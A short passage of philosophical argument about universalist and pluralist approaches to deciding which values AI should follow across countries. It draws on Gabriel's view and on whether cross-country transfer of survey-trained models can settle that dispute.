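The strongest reply to the pluralist is that the same objection applies within countries. If Americans have no right to decide for Tajiks, it isn't obvious that Tajik men have a right to decide for Tajik women, or a majority for a minority. Gabriel rejects the idea that whoever governs a territory may decide how AI is used there, and argues that some limits should hold even where oppressive practices are popular. A pluralist can accept such limits and still insist that people in B help decide what those limits mean in practice. For example, people who agree that AI should be fair may still disagree about whether fairness requires only unbiased procedures or also a fair division of the benefits.

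Evidence about transfer can't resolve the dispute between universalists and pluralists. Suppose a model trained only on American survey answers predicted opinion perfectly in every country. The universalist would have good evidence of agreement, but the pluralist could still ask who gave the developers authority to act on it. If the model instead failed in one country, that would suggest people there disagree with Americans on some questions, but it wouldn't show who is right. A universalist could still defend a right that most people there reject, and a pluralist could still argue that they should be consulted about it.
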